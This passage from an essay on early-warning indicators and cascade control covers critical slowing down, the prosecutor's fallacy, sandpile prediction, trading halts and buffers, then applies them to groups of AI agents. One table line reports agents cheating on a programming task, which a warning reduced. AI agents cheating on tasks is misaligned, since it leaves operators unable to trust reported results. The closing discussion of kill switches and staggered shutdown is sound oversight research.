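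Variance is even easier to misread. If k stays the same and the shocks become about 3.2 times as strong, variance rises tenfold but autocorrelation does not change. A rise in variance alone therefore isn't evidence that the pull is weakening.

### From fluctuations to an alarm

In a 2009 review, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed that rising variance and autocorrelation could warn of sudden shifts in many complex systems, including financial markets. Researchers look for such a rise using a rolling window. *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) uses a four-step version of this method.

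1. Take the logarithms of the last 200 daily prices before a crisis and subtract a smoothed trend.
2. Calculate the variability and the lag-one autocorrelation of what remains over the first 100 days.
3. Move the 100-day window forward one day at a time, repeating the calculation until the window reaches the crisis.
4. Measure how consistently each indicator rose, using Kendall's τ.

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of dates in which the later value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. It ranges from −1 to 1. For example, in the series 0.60, 0.65, 0.63, 0.70, the later value is higher in five of the six pairs and lower in one, so τ is 0.67. An operator could raise an alarm whenever τ exceeds a chosen threshold.

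Neighbouring windows share 99 of their 100 days, so an indicator drifts smoothly and can easily show a strong trend by chance. Before the crash of October 1987, the autocorrelation of the S&P 500 rose with a τ of 0.78. Under a test that ignores the overlap, the probability of such a trend arising by chance is practically zero. But when Diks and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial price histories by resampling the index's real daily returns, 4.5% of them had a trend at least as strong.

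### What the method requires

Autocorrelation can give early warning only if the system's pull back toward equilibrium weakens slowly, over a period much longer than one window, and each window contains enough data. With 100 observations, an estimated autocorrelation near 0.9 is typically wrong by about 0.04, so an analyst can barely distinguish 0.90 from 0.95. With 1,000 observations, the typical error is about 0.014. But a longer window reacts more slowly, and a system may collapse before the indicator has changed much.

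The pull must also fade smoothly to zero as the instability approaches. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) warns that analysts easily overlook this assumption. Variance can rise when no transition is coming or stay flat when one is, and some sudden transitions may give no warning.

The web service that clients overload with retries can become vulnerable while still recovering from small bursts almost as fast as before. With a capacity of 100 requests per second, it is vulnerable to large bursts once normal traffic exceeds about 33. After a small burst, the queue drains at 70 requests per second when traffic is 30 and at 65 when traffic is 35, so an indicator of slowing down would hardly change. The supply-chain model of Martin and colleagues has the same problem, and a conventional stability test also fails to detect the danger there.

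In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) write only that early-warning indicators can sometimes estimate a rise in fragility.

### Seven Bitcoin crashes

*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) tested the indicators on seven waves of forced Bitcoin sales, including the one of 10 October 2025. The results can depend on the window and on how the trend is removed, so the paper tried 39 combinations of settings for each series. The table gives the share of combinations in which autocorrelation rose significantly before the crash. Open interest is the total value of outstanding contracts, and the order ratio compares buying with selling by traders who accept the current price.

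| Crash | Price | Open interest | Order ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 67% | 38% | no data |
| November 2022 | 67% | 54% | 26% |
| August 2024 | 72% | 8% | 3% |
| December 2024 | 79% | 26% | 13% |
| February 2025 | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| April 2025 | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| October 2025 | 10% | 59% | 74% |

No series gave a warning before all seven crashes. In October 2025 the warning appeared in borrowing and order flow but not in the price, while in August 2024 the pattern was the reverse.

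The price showed no warning signs before the crashes of February and October 2025, in which unscheduled tariff news moved the market within minutes. Garcia Seuma suggests that these crashes had no gradual approach to detect, whereas the other five developed over hours or days. This explanation comes from the same seven events, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

A fall in the variance of the order ratio was the only change that preceded every crash for which data exist. Garcia Seuma interprets this fall as orders becoming persistently one-sided. In four of the six cases, it was steeper than in 95% of 300 ordinary periods. This is good evidence of a real difference, but it would make a poor alarm, because applying that threshold once a day from 2022 to 2025 would raise about 70 false alarms and miss two of the six crashes.

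### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Garcia Seuma's comparison with ordinary periods guards against an error that Boettiger and Hastings demonstrated with a simulated animal population in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). In their simulations, a population of about 500 is stable, but one that falls below about 250 dies out because births no longer keep up with deaths. Conditions never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 of them still collapsed by chance.

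Boettiger and Hastings found that the usual indicators, variance and autocorrelation, rose more often just before these chance collapses than in a random sample of runs. A population can die out by chance only if many disturbances in a row push it downward, and this pattern looks much like slow recovery. A researcher who examined only collapsed populations would wrongly conclude that the rising indicators were evidence of growing fragility.

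Boettiger and Hastings argue that whether a warning before a real collapse is useful depends on what caused the collapse. These populations were still likely to recover when the warning appeared. Most others that declined as far would have returned to normal, so an operator who acted on the alarm would usually have acted unnecessarily.

Fitting an explicit model of a system approaching a tipping point to the same data produced false warnings in none of the 266 cases, although the method can still make this error. Experiments with many identical copies of a system avoid the problem, because researchers can count the copies that do not collapse. Systems of AI agents are easy to copy, unlike economies.

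### A century of stock-market crashes

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes. Variance rose strongly in most cases, but autocorrelation showed little or no trend. By the formulas above, this suggests that the shocks grew stronger while the pull stayed the same. Guttal and colleagues infer that growing disturbances may have caused the crashes while the markets were still far from a tipping point.

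This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that markets drift toward a critical point before they crash. A chain of automated trades can finish within seconds, so it looks like a single large shock in daily prices. If R rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and all the trades in a chain push the price the same way, each piece of news moves the price five times as far, but one day's movement is no better a guide to the next. Daily data could therefore show stronger shocks with no slowing down even if the market was getting closer to its critical point.

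Guttal and colleagues also searched 115 years of the Dow Jones index for every period in which variability rose with a τ above 0.9, and found 16.

| What followed | Number of signals |
|---|---|
| One of the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 | 5 |
| A smaller crisis, such as the panic of 1907 | 4 |
| No known crisis | 7 |

The indicator was right nine times out of 16, but it does little to show when a crash will come. By the dates Guttal and colleagues list, the signal was on for about 22 of the 115 years, including more than four years before the crash of 2000. They also count a signal that ended in May 1927 as a warning of the crash of October 1929. If that signal was a false alarm, the indicator was right only eight times out of 16.

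Diks and colleagues found even less. They ran 36 tests on the crises of 1987, 1997, 2000 and 2008, using every combination of six series, three indicators and two lengths of history. Only two tests gave results with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about as many as would be expected if no indicator worked. One result, from the interest rates at which banks lent to each other before 2008, disappeared when they corrected for a change in the shape of the data. The other, the rise in autocorrelation before October 1987, became a fall when they used 500 days of prices instead of 200.

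Diks and colleagues did not confirm the consistent rise in variance either, but they used shorter windows than Guttal and colleagues and partly different crises, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Both give little reason to expect critical slowing down before a stock-market crash. Diks and colleagues offer several explanations, including outside shocks and the behaviour of prices. Share prices are close to a random walk, so their autocorrelation is near 1 even in safe times and has little room to rise.

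### Order flow and the 2010 flash crash

Some researchers have looked for warnings in orders instead of prices. The best-known measure is VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading, which David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara developed. It measures how one-sided orders are. Market makers tend to lose money to better-informed traders, so they may withdraw when orders become too one-sided.

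1. Divide trading into buckets of equal volume, each a fiftieth of an average day's trading.
2. Use the direction of price changes to estimate how much of each bucket came from buyers and how much from sellers.
3. Take the difference between the two as a share of the bucket's volume, and average it over the last 50 buckets.

If sellers accounted for 75% of the volume in every bucket and buyers for 25%, VPIN would be 0.5. Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN was unusually high before the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and proposed it as a real-time warning.

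Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. In their calculations, VPIN peaked after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly. They attributed most of its apparent success to a mechanical link with the pace of trading. The original method labels all the trades in a minute as either buying or selling. When trading is slow, a bucket covers many minutes and the labels partly cancel out, but when trading is fast, a single minute can fill a bucket, which then looks completely one-sided. VPIN therefore partly measured how busy the market was, which trading volume already shows.

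### Networks and trained classifiers

A single time series cannot show whether the parts of a system are becoming more closely connected, so other indicators combine many series. According to *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets*, research suggests that certain changes in the structure of financial networks precede abrupt shifts. Diks and colleagues cite work by Rick Quax and others that found a warning in interest-rate contracts before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

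Such measures are better suited to studying cascades than the variance of one price. But a test on Lehman Brothers uses a known collapse, so it has the weakness that Boettiger and Hastings describe. Rising correlations can also reflect a common response to shared news rather than a higher R.

Neural networks can also be trained to recognize an approaching collapse. In 2021, Thomas Bury and colleagues trained one on simulated systems nearing several kinds of instability. On 268 series from models and real systems, it was considerably more accurate than variance and autocorrelation, and it could also predict which kind of instability was coming. But the simulated systems approached their tipping points gradually, so there is no reason to expect the network to warn of a sudden shock.

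### A system that is always near its critical point

Self-organized criticality is a special problem for early warning because a sandpile that has settled at its critical point is no longer approaching it, so there is no trend to detect. Many physicists have therefore assumed that the sandpile's large avalanches are unpredictable, since any small one might grow.

But the amount of sand still varies slightly, and this variation can warn of large avalanches. Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026), in *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, simulated Manna's randomized version of the sandpile, in which a cell topples when it holds two grains. On a grid 128 cells wide, they defined an extreme avalanche as one with more than about 220,000 topplings, or 13 per cell. Only 1,309 of the 500 million grains they dropped in the test run set off such an avalanche.

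Density alone was a strong predictor of extreme avalanches. When Orzechowski and colleagues compared a random state that preceded an extreme avalanche with a random quiet state, the first had more grains about 97% of the time.

Before extreme avalanches, the centre of the grid was also unusually full compared with the edges. In pairs of states with exactly the same number of grains, a measure of this contrast identified the one that preceded an extreme avalanche 97% of the time. Orzechowski and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that an avalanche in an overloaded centre can grow larger because it has further to travel before grains fall off. For a population of agents, this is another reason not to rely on the average buffer.

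A neural network trained on complete pictures of the grid was no more accurate than a simple formula that combined density and contrast. Most of the network's success could have come from counting grains, so a high score is not evidence that a classifier has discovered a subtle pattern. Anyone who trains a classifier to predict failures among AI agents should first check whether the number of waiting tasks predicts them just as well.

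Success in predicting large avalanches depends on the model. *Universal predictability of large avalanches in the Manna sandpile model* reports success only for avalanches beyond the power-law range. *Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles* (Shah, 2025) says earlier studies found that such avalanches remain predictable in very large Manna piles but apparently not in the original sandpile of Bak and colleagues. It studies a third model, in which grains move only downhill, and proves that density helps to predict large avalanches in small piles but that this advantage vanishes as the pile grows.

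Another method uses only the times of past avalanches. A large avalanche removes many grains, so another is unlikely in the same place for a while, and an operator can switch off the alarm during that time. Shah cites earlier work in which this method worked only because the piles were small. In the downhill model it also works in very large piles, but only when the operator watches a narrow strip. Across a wide pile, large avalanches in distant places are unrelated, so the method is only about one percentage point better than guessing. An operator who monitors a whole market or fleet of agents could miss local warnings for the same reason.

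Within a single avalanche, the opposite rule applies. *Data-driven prediction of thresholded time series of rainfall and self-organized criticality models* (Deluca, Moloney and Corral, 2015) tracks the number of toppling cells over time in the Manna model. Bursts of activity cluster, so the best time for an alarm is just after the most recent burst, and the most intense bursts are the most predictable. In rainfall data from the Pacific island of Manus, heavier rain was not consistently more predictable, which suggests that a method that works in a sandpile model may work less well in a natural system.

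*Avalanche prediction in Self-organized systems* (2008) reports an experiment in which the internal structure of a real two-dimensional pile of beads changed detectably before large avalanches. But the experimenters knew the position of every bead. For a similar warning, a regulator would need similarly complete data on traders' debts or servers' spare capacity.

### How many alarms would be false

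Even an accurate indicator can give mostly false alarms if the event it predicts is rare. Orzechowski and colleagues report the share of extreme avalanches without an alarm plus the share of quiet moments with one. This sum was 0.17 for density alone and 0.06 for density and contrast together. The figures in the table come from applying these error rates to all 500 million grains, assuming that each sum divides equally between the two kinds of error.

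| | Density alone | Density and contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme avalanches with an alarm | 1,198 | 1,270 |
| Extreme avalanches without an alarm | 111 | 39 |
| False alarms | 42.5 million | 15 million |
| False alarms for each correct one | about 35,000 | about 12,000 |

The indicator recognizes over 90% of the extreme avalanches, but more than 99.99% of its alarms are false. That percentage exaggerates the nuisance, because the density changes slowly and one long alarm can cover thousands of grains. On average, an extreme avalanche follows about one grain in 380,000, and the better indicator identifies periods when the risk is about 30 times higher.

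An indicator with many false alarms is suitable for triggering minor, reversible precautions, but not a shutdown. A bank could ask for extra confirmation of transfers on 3% of days, but an exchange could not halt trading that often.

### Alarms for AI agents, and agents that react to alarms

Indicators for AI agents are at a much earlier stage. Kohli's fragility index predicted losses in simulated markets, and Song and Cai's stress measure weakly predicted natural failures in agents that worked alone. Nobody appears to have tested whether a group of AI agents slows down before it fails.

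Such a test could be more direct than one on a market, because researchers could plant small errors in the agents' work and measure how quickly the group recovers instead of inferring this from fluctuations. Changes in the strength of outside shocks would matter much less. If the number of errors that each planted error directly triggers follows a Poisson distribution, 800 planted errors would be enough to estimate an R near 0.9 with a standard error of about 0.03, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 0.8. Planting small errors would still not reveal the danger in a group that only a large disturbance can overwhelm, like the service with the retrying clients.

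AI agents can also monitor early-warning indicators. Diks and colleagues describe market participants as "atoms that can think" and note that a warning might cause or hasten the crisis it predicts. If many agents sell as soon as an indicator crosses a certain value, the warning itself causes them to sell together. They would not need a regulator to publish the indicator, because the exchange data that Garcia Seuma used are free. Agents built on the same model might well calculate the same indicator and choose similar thresholds.

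These reactions also make it hard to judge an indicator by its record. Suppose that a crash would follow two out of ten alarms if no agent reacted. If the agents' reactions also cause crashes after three of the other eight, the indicator seems right half of the time. If the agents instead reduce their borrowing and prevent both crashes, it seems wrong every time, although it has done what its designers wanted.

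A regulator could separate these effects by calculating an indicator in secret and publishing a random half of its alarms. The warnings would be doing harm if crashes were more common after the published alarms than after the secret ones, and helping if they were less common. The secret alarms would also show how accurate the indicator is when nobody reacts to it. This would work only if the indicator used data that the agents do not have, such as confidential records of who owes how much to whom.

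## Keeping a system away from its critical point

An alarm is useful only if the operator can then make a large cascade less likely. The obvious measure is to stop small cascades early, but this can backfire if the stress they would have released stays in the system. Forest fires are the standard example.

### Fire suppression

Putting out a fire leaves fuel for a later one. It also changes which fires burn, because mild fires are much easier to stop than intense ones. In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call the first effect the suppression paradox and the second the suppression bias. The bias occurs even without a build-up of fuel, so a record dominated by huge fires doesn't prove that suppression caused them. According to *The fire suppression bias*, the US Forest Service stops nearly 99% of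 fires before they reach 300 acres, and the remaining 1% account for 98% of the burned area.

Almost every landscape has some fire suppression, so Kreider and colleagues lacked a real comparison group and simulated thousands of fires that differed only in how firefighters responded. The strongest suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned severely. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. But the total burned area was still smaller than without suppression.

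Fuel matters more in some landscapes than in others. *Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of conifer forests in the western United States. Prescribed burning, which means deliberately setting fires under controlled conditions, made later wildfires 62% to 72% less severe, whether or not foresters also thinned the trees. The benefit of such treatments fell by more than half after ten years. *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes* (Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais, 1999) found that fires in Californian shrubland had not become larger since 1910 and that large fires there did not depend on old fuel.

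On this evidence, suppression makes the fires that escape it more severe and, in some forests, lets fuel build up, but it does not generally increase the total area burned. Foresters have to repeat prescribed burns, and Kreider, Urbanski and Fargione (2026) calculate in *Prescribed fire is unlikely to reduce net PM2.5 emissions in most locations* that in most landscapes these burns currently add more smoke particles than they prevent.

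### Triggering small avalanches on purpose

*Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models* (Cajueiro and Andrade, 2013) tests the equivalent of prescribed burning on a sandpile in which grains move only downhill and a cell topples when it holds two grains. The controller protects one region of the pile. It uses a simulated copy of that region to check whether adding a grain to any cell would set off an avalanche of at least a chosen size. If so, it pushes the grain already on that cell downhill before another lands.

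Large avalanches became much rarer. The controller intervened 0.32 times per time step when the chosen size was 4, and 0.12 times when it was 8. Emptying full cells at random worked much worse, so the method depends on knowing the state of every cell.

*Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza, 2013) describes a controller with less power. Every node in the network has three neighbours and topples when it holds three grains, sending one to each neighbour. Each grain has a 5% chance of disappearing on the way. The controller can influence only how often a new grain lands on a node that already holds two, which starts a cascade.

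Each toppling removes an average of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 grains, so about 6.7 topplings must occur for every grain added, whatever the controller does. If 99% of new grains start a cascade, the mean cascade has about 6.7 topplings. If the controller avoids full nodes so well that only 5% of new grains start one, the mean is about 133. The branching ratio R, calculated with the formulas of Noël and colleagues, is 0.79 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, so avoiding cascades pushes this system toward its critical point.

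Triggering cascades more often doesn't change the average number of topplings per grain, so it is worthwhile only if harm grows faster than cascade size. Noël and colleagues found that when large cascades are disproportionately costly and quiet periods are profitable, the best policy is often to trigger cascades at an intermediate rate.

The average is fixed in their model because grains can leave only during cascades. *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller that can also remove a grain just before each new one lands, at a fixed cost. For a line of 99 cells, the paper's formulas give a mean avalanche of about 842 topplings without intervention. If removing a grain costs as much as 50 topplings, the best policy is to clear the middle 81 cells and ignore the nine at each end. The mean avalanche then has fewer than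 two topplings, and the total cost per added grain falls from 842 to about 47, but the controller must remove a grain before 91% of additions. If removing a grain costs more than 1,250 topplings, the best policy is never to intervene.

Preventing small cascades is therefore dangerous mainly when nothing else relieves the stress. If AI agents postpone failed tasks, the backlog can cause a larger overload later unless an operator cancels those tasks.

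### Trading halts

Trading halts are the best-tested way to interrupt a cascade in a real system, because exchanges have used them for decades. A halt gives slower buyers time to arrive, as seems to have happened during the five-second pause on 6 May 2010.

After that crash, American exchanges introduced trading pauses for single shares, then replaced them with price bands from April 2013. In an example from the "limit up-limit down" (LULD) Plan, a share that closed at $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.

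Regulators also revised the market-wide halts, which date from 1988. Under the current thresholds, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close and again if it falls 13%, and a fall of 20% ends the day's trading (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*).

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the price bands permanent. It cites evidence that they reduced both brief, extreme price swings and the number of trades that exchanges later had to cancel. When offers reached the edge of a band, they moved away within five seconds more than 90% of the time. Narrowing a band prevents more trades at absurd prices but also blocks more justified price changes.

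The bands had serious side effects on 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's. Other safeguards had delayed the opening of trading in nearly half of the shares that such funds held. Market makers need those share prices to value a fund, so the delays made it harder to trade the funds safely, and falling fund prices then triggered the halts.

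Market participants told the SEC that the bands had prevented many erroneous trades but that five-minute halts were too short for prices to settle, so exchanges soon halted some funds again. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that exchanges had halted one fund 11 times. It also compared three funds that follow the S&P 500. Two stayed fairly close to the price of index futures, while the third strayed far from it and was halted twice. Between those halts, the gap between its buying and selling prices was more than 250 times its usual size. The comparison can't show whether the halts caused this disorder or resulted from it.

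In November 2017, exchanges changed how trading resumes. A paused share must now wait for an auction on its main exchange, and the auction can last longer and accept a wider range of prices if necessary. The SEC reported in 2019 that this had worked well, including in the volatile market of February 2018, but the market had not had another day like 24 August 2015 to test it.

### Selling before the halt

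The prospect of a halt can also cause selling. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know they can't sell during a halt. As the market nears the threshold, some sell early to avoid being stuck, which brings the halt closer. This is called the magnet effect. In E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, volatility rose faster as the market approached a threshold, but this is not conclusive evidence of the effect because markets mostly approach a threshold on turbulent days.

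Circuit breakers faced a harsher test in China in January 2016. A 5% move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. The market reached both limits on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analysed more than 30 million observations and found that shares tended to fall further as the market neared a limit. This effect was stronger before the day-long halt than before the 15-minute one, as one would expect if traders feared being unable to trade.

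*Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, by contrast, finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, by Kim, Suardi and Zhao, still concludes that the halts failed to calm the market. Stopping rules can also reinforce one another. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that, for a small group of Chinese shares, the magnet effect of their individual upper price limits became up to six times as strong when a market-wide halt was near.

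China's experience is a reason to set the thresholds for trading halts well outside normal price movements and to keep the halts short, but not to abandon halts altogether. Hui Chen, quoted by Vereckey, advises regulators to look also for direct signs of disorder. American markets halted four times in March 2020, although Chen saw no obvious sign that the markets had stopped working.

### Minimum buffers

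Halts interrupt a cascade after it has started, whereas larger buffers lower R beforehand. Premise 2 implies that agents will not voluntarily hold large enough buffers, because part of the benefit goes to others.

In the branching process, one failure leads to R/(1 − R) further failures on average. If each failure costs the failing agent $1,000, an agent that prevents its own failure saves itself $1,000. It also saves others an average of $1,000 at R = 0.5, $9,000 at R = 0.9 and $99,000 at R = 0.99. The gap between private and shared benefit is therefore widest near the critical point.

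A regulator could charge agents for the harm their failures are expected to cause others, or require a minimum buffer. A charge lets agents with expensive buffers pay instead of holding them, but the regulator needs a good estimate of R to set it correctly. If R is 0.9 and the regulator believes it is 0.8, the charge per failure will be $4,000 instead of $9,000, and agents may trim their buffers further. A minimum keeps agents from trimming their buffers below the required level, but the regulator still has to choose that level.

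The critical value is usually unknown, but setting the minimum too low does more harm than setting it too high. In the delay model with five inputs per task, a minimum of 5 minutes wastes about one minute per step, while with a minimum of 3 minutes the average delay reaches an hour after about 60 steps. It is therefore safer to start with a generous minimum and lower it slowly.

While lowering the minimum buffer, the regulator should measure R by planting small faults, because the system can stay calm until it is almost critical. If estimates of R can be wrong by 0.2, stopping when the measured R reaches 0.7 would keep the true value at or below 0.9. The minimum has to rise if agents start to depend on more inputs, because that raises the critical buffer.

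Buffers can be expensive in normal times. The web service with the retrying clients could recover from any burst if its capacity rose from 100 to just over 180 requests per second, but two-thirds of that capacity would be idle at its normal load of 60. Limiting retries to 10% of new requests would cap the load at 66, which the existing servers could handle, but some requests would fail that another retry would have saved. Alternative suppliers can similarly replace some stocks of parts, and a moderate number of links between networks can absorb some load.

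A buffer can't absorb shocks if agents must keep it intact during a crisis, so the rule should let them use it and rebuild it gradually. An order to refill it at once could make them all sell or stop work at the same time. International bank rules include a buffer of this kind, which regulators can build up in good times and release in bad ones.

### Measures for groups of AI agents

Operators could apply the same ideas to AI agents, but most of the evidence comes from simulations or simpler software.

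| Measure | Evidence so far | Status for groups of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on new tasks and retries | Making teams merge results before expanding their work raised task success by 2% to 12%. Limiting incoming work helped to end the 2025 Amazon outage. | Limits on expansion tested; limits on retries only proposed |
| Warnings between agents | One warning cut the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12 of 80. | Tested on one programming problem |
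| Staggered action | Spreading trades over five days reduced the largest losses by 24% in a simulated market. | Tested only with rule-based agents |
| Different thresholds for risk rules | Varied settings reduced those losses by 52%. | Tested only with rule-based agents |
| Spare capacity for checking work | Larger buffers prevent cascades in models of delays and supply chains. | Proposal |
| A cap on how many agents can stop at once | Amazon planned a similar cap after its health checks removed too much capacity. | Proposal |

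A rate limit works best if each agent has its own allowance. If 100 agents share a quota of 10,000 calls per hour, each has a reason to use it before the others do, much as traders sell before a trading halt. If each agent has its own 100 calls per hour, it gains nothing by hurrying. But individual limits do not prevent all the agents from acting in the same second, so operators would also need to stagger their starting times or add random delays.

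Stopping an agent can spread a failure if its unfinished tasks move to others. Suppose ten agents each handle 9 tasks per minute and can handle at most 10. If one stops, the other nine must handle 10 each, which is their limit. If a second stops, the remaining eight must handle 11.25 each, which exceeds it. With a limit of 12, the group could lose two agents but not three. An operator should therefore hold or cancel the tasks of stopped agents when too little spare capacity remains, and restart agents a few at a time.

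Staggered stopping is the wrong response when all agents share a dangerous fault, such as a compromised model. Any agent left running could do further harm, so the operator needs a way to stop them all immediately, like the kill switches that central bankers have discussed for markets. An automatic system would have to distinguish such a fault from an ordinary overload, and a false alarm would cause the simultaneous shutdown that the staggered rules are meant to prevent. As a compromise, operators could let load limits stop only a few agents at a time and reserve the full shutdown for direct evidence of a shared fault. They could test both rules on copies of the same group by overloading some and planting a faulty model in others.
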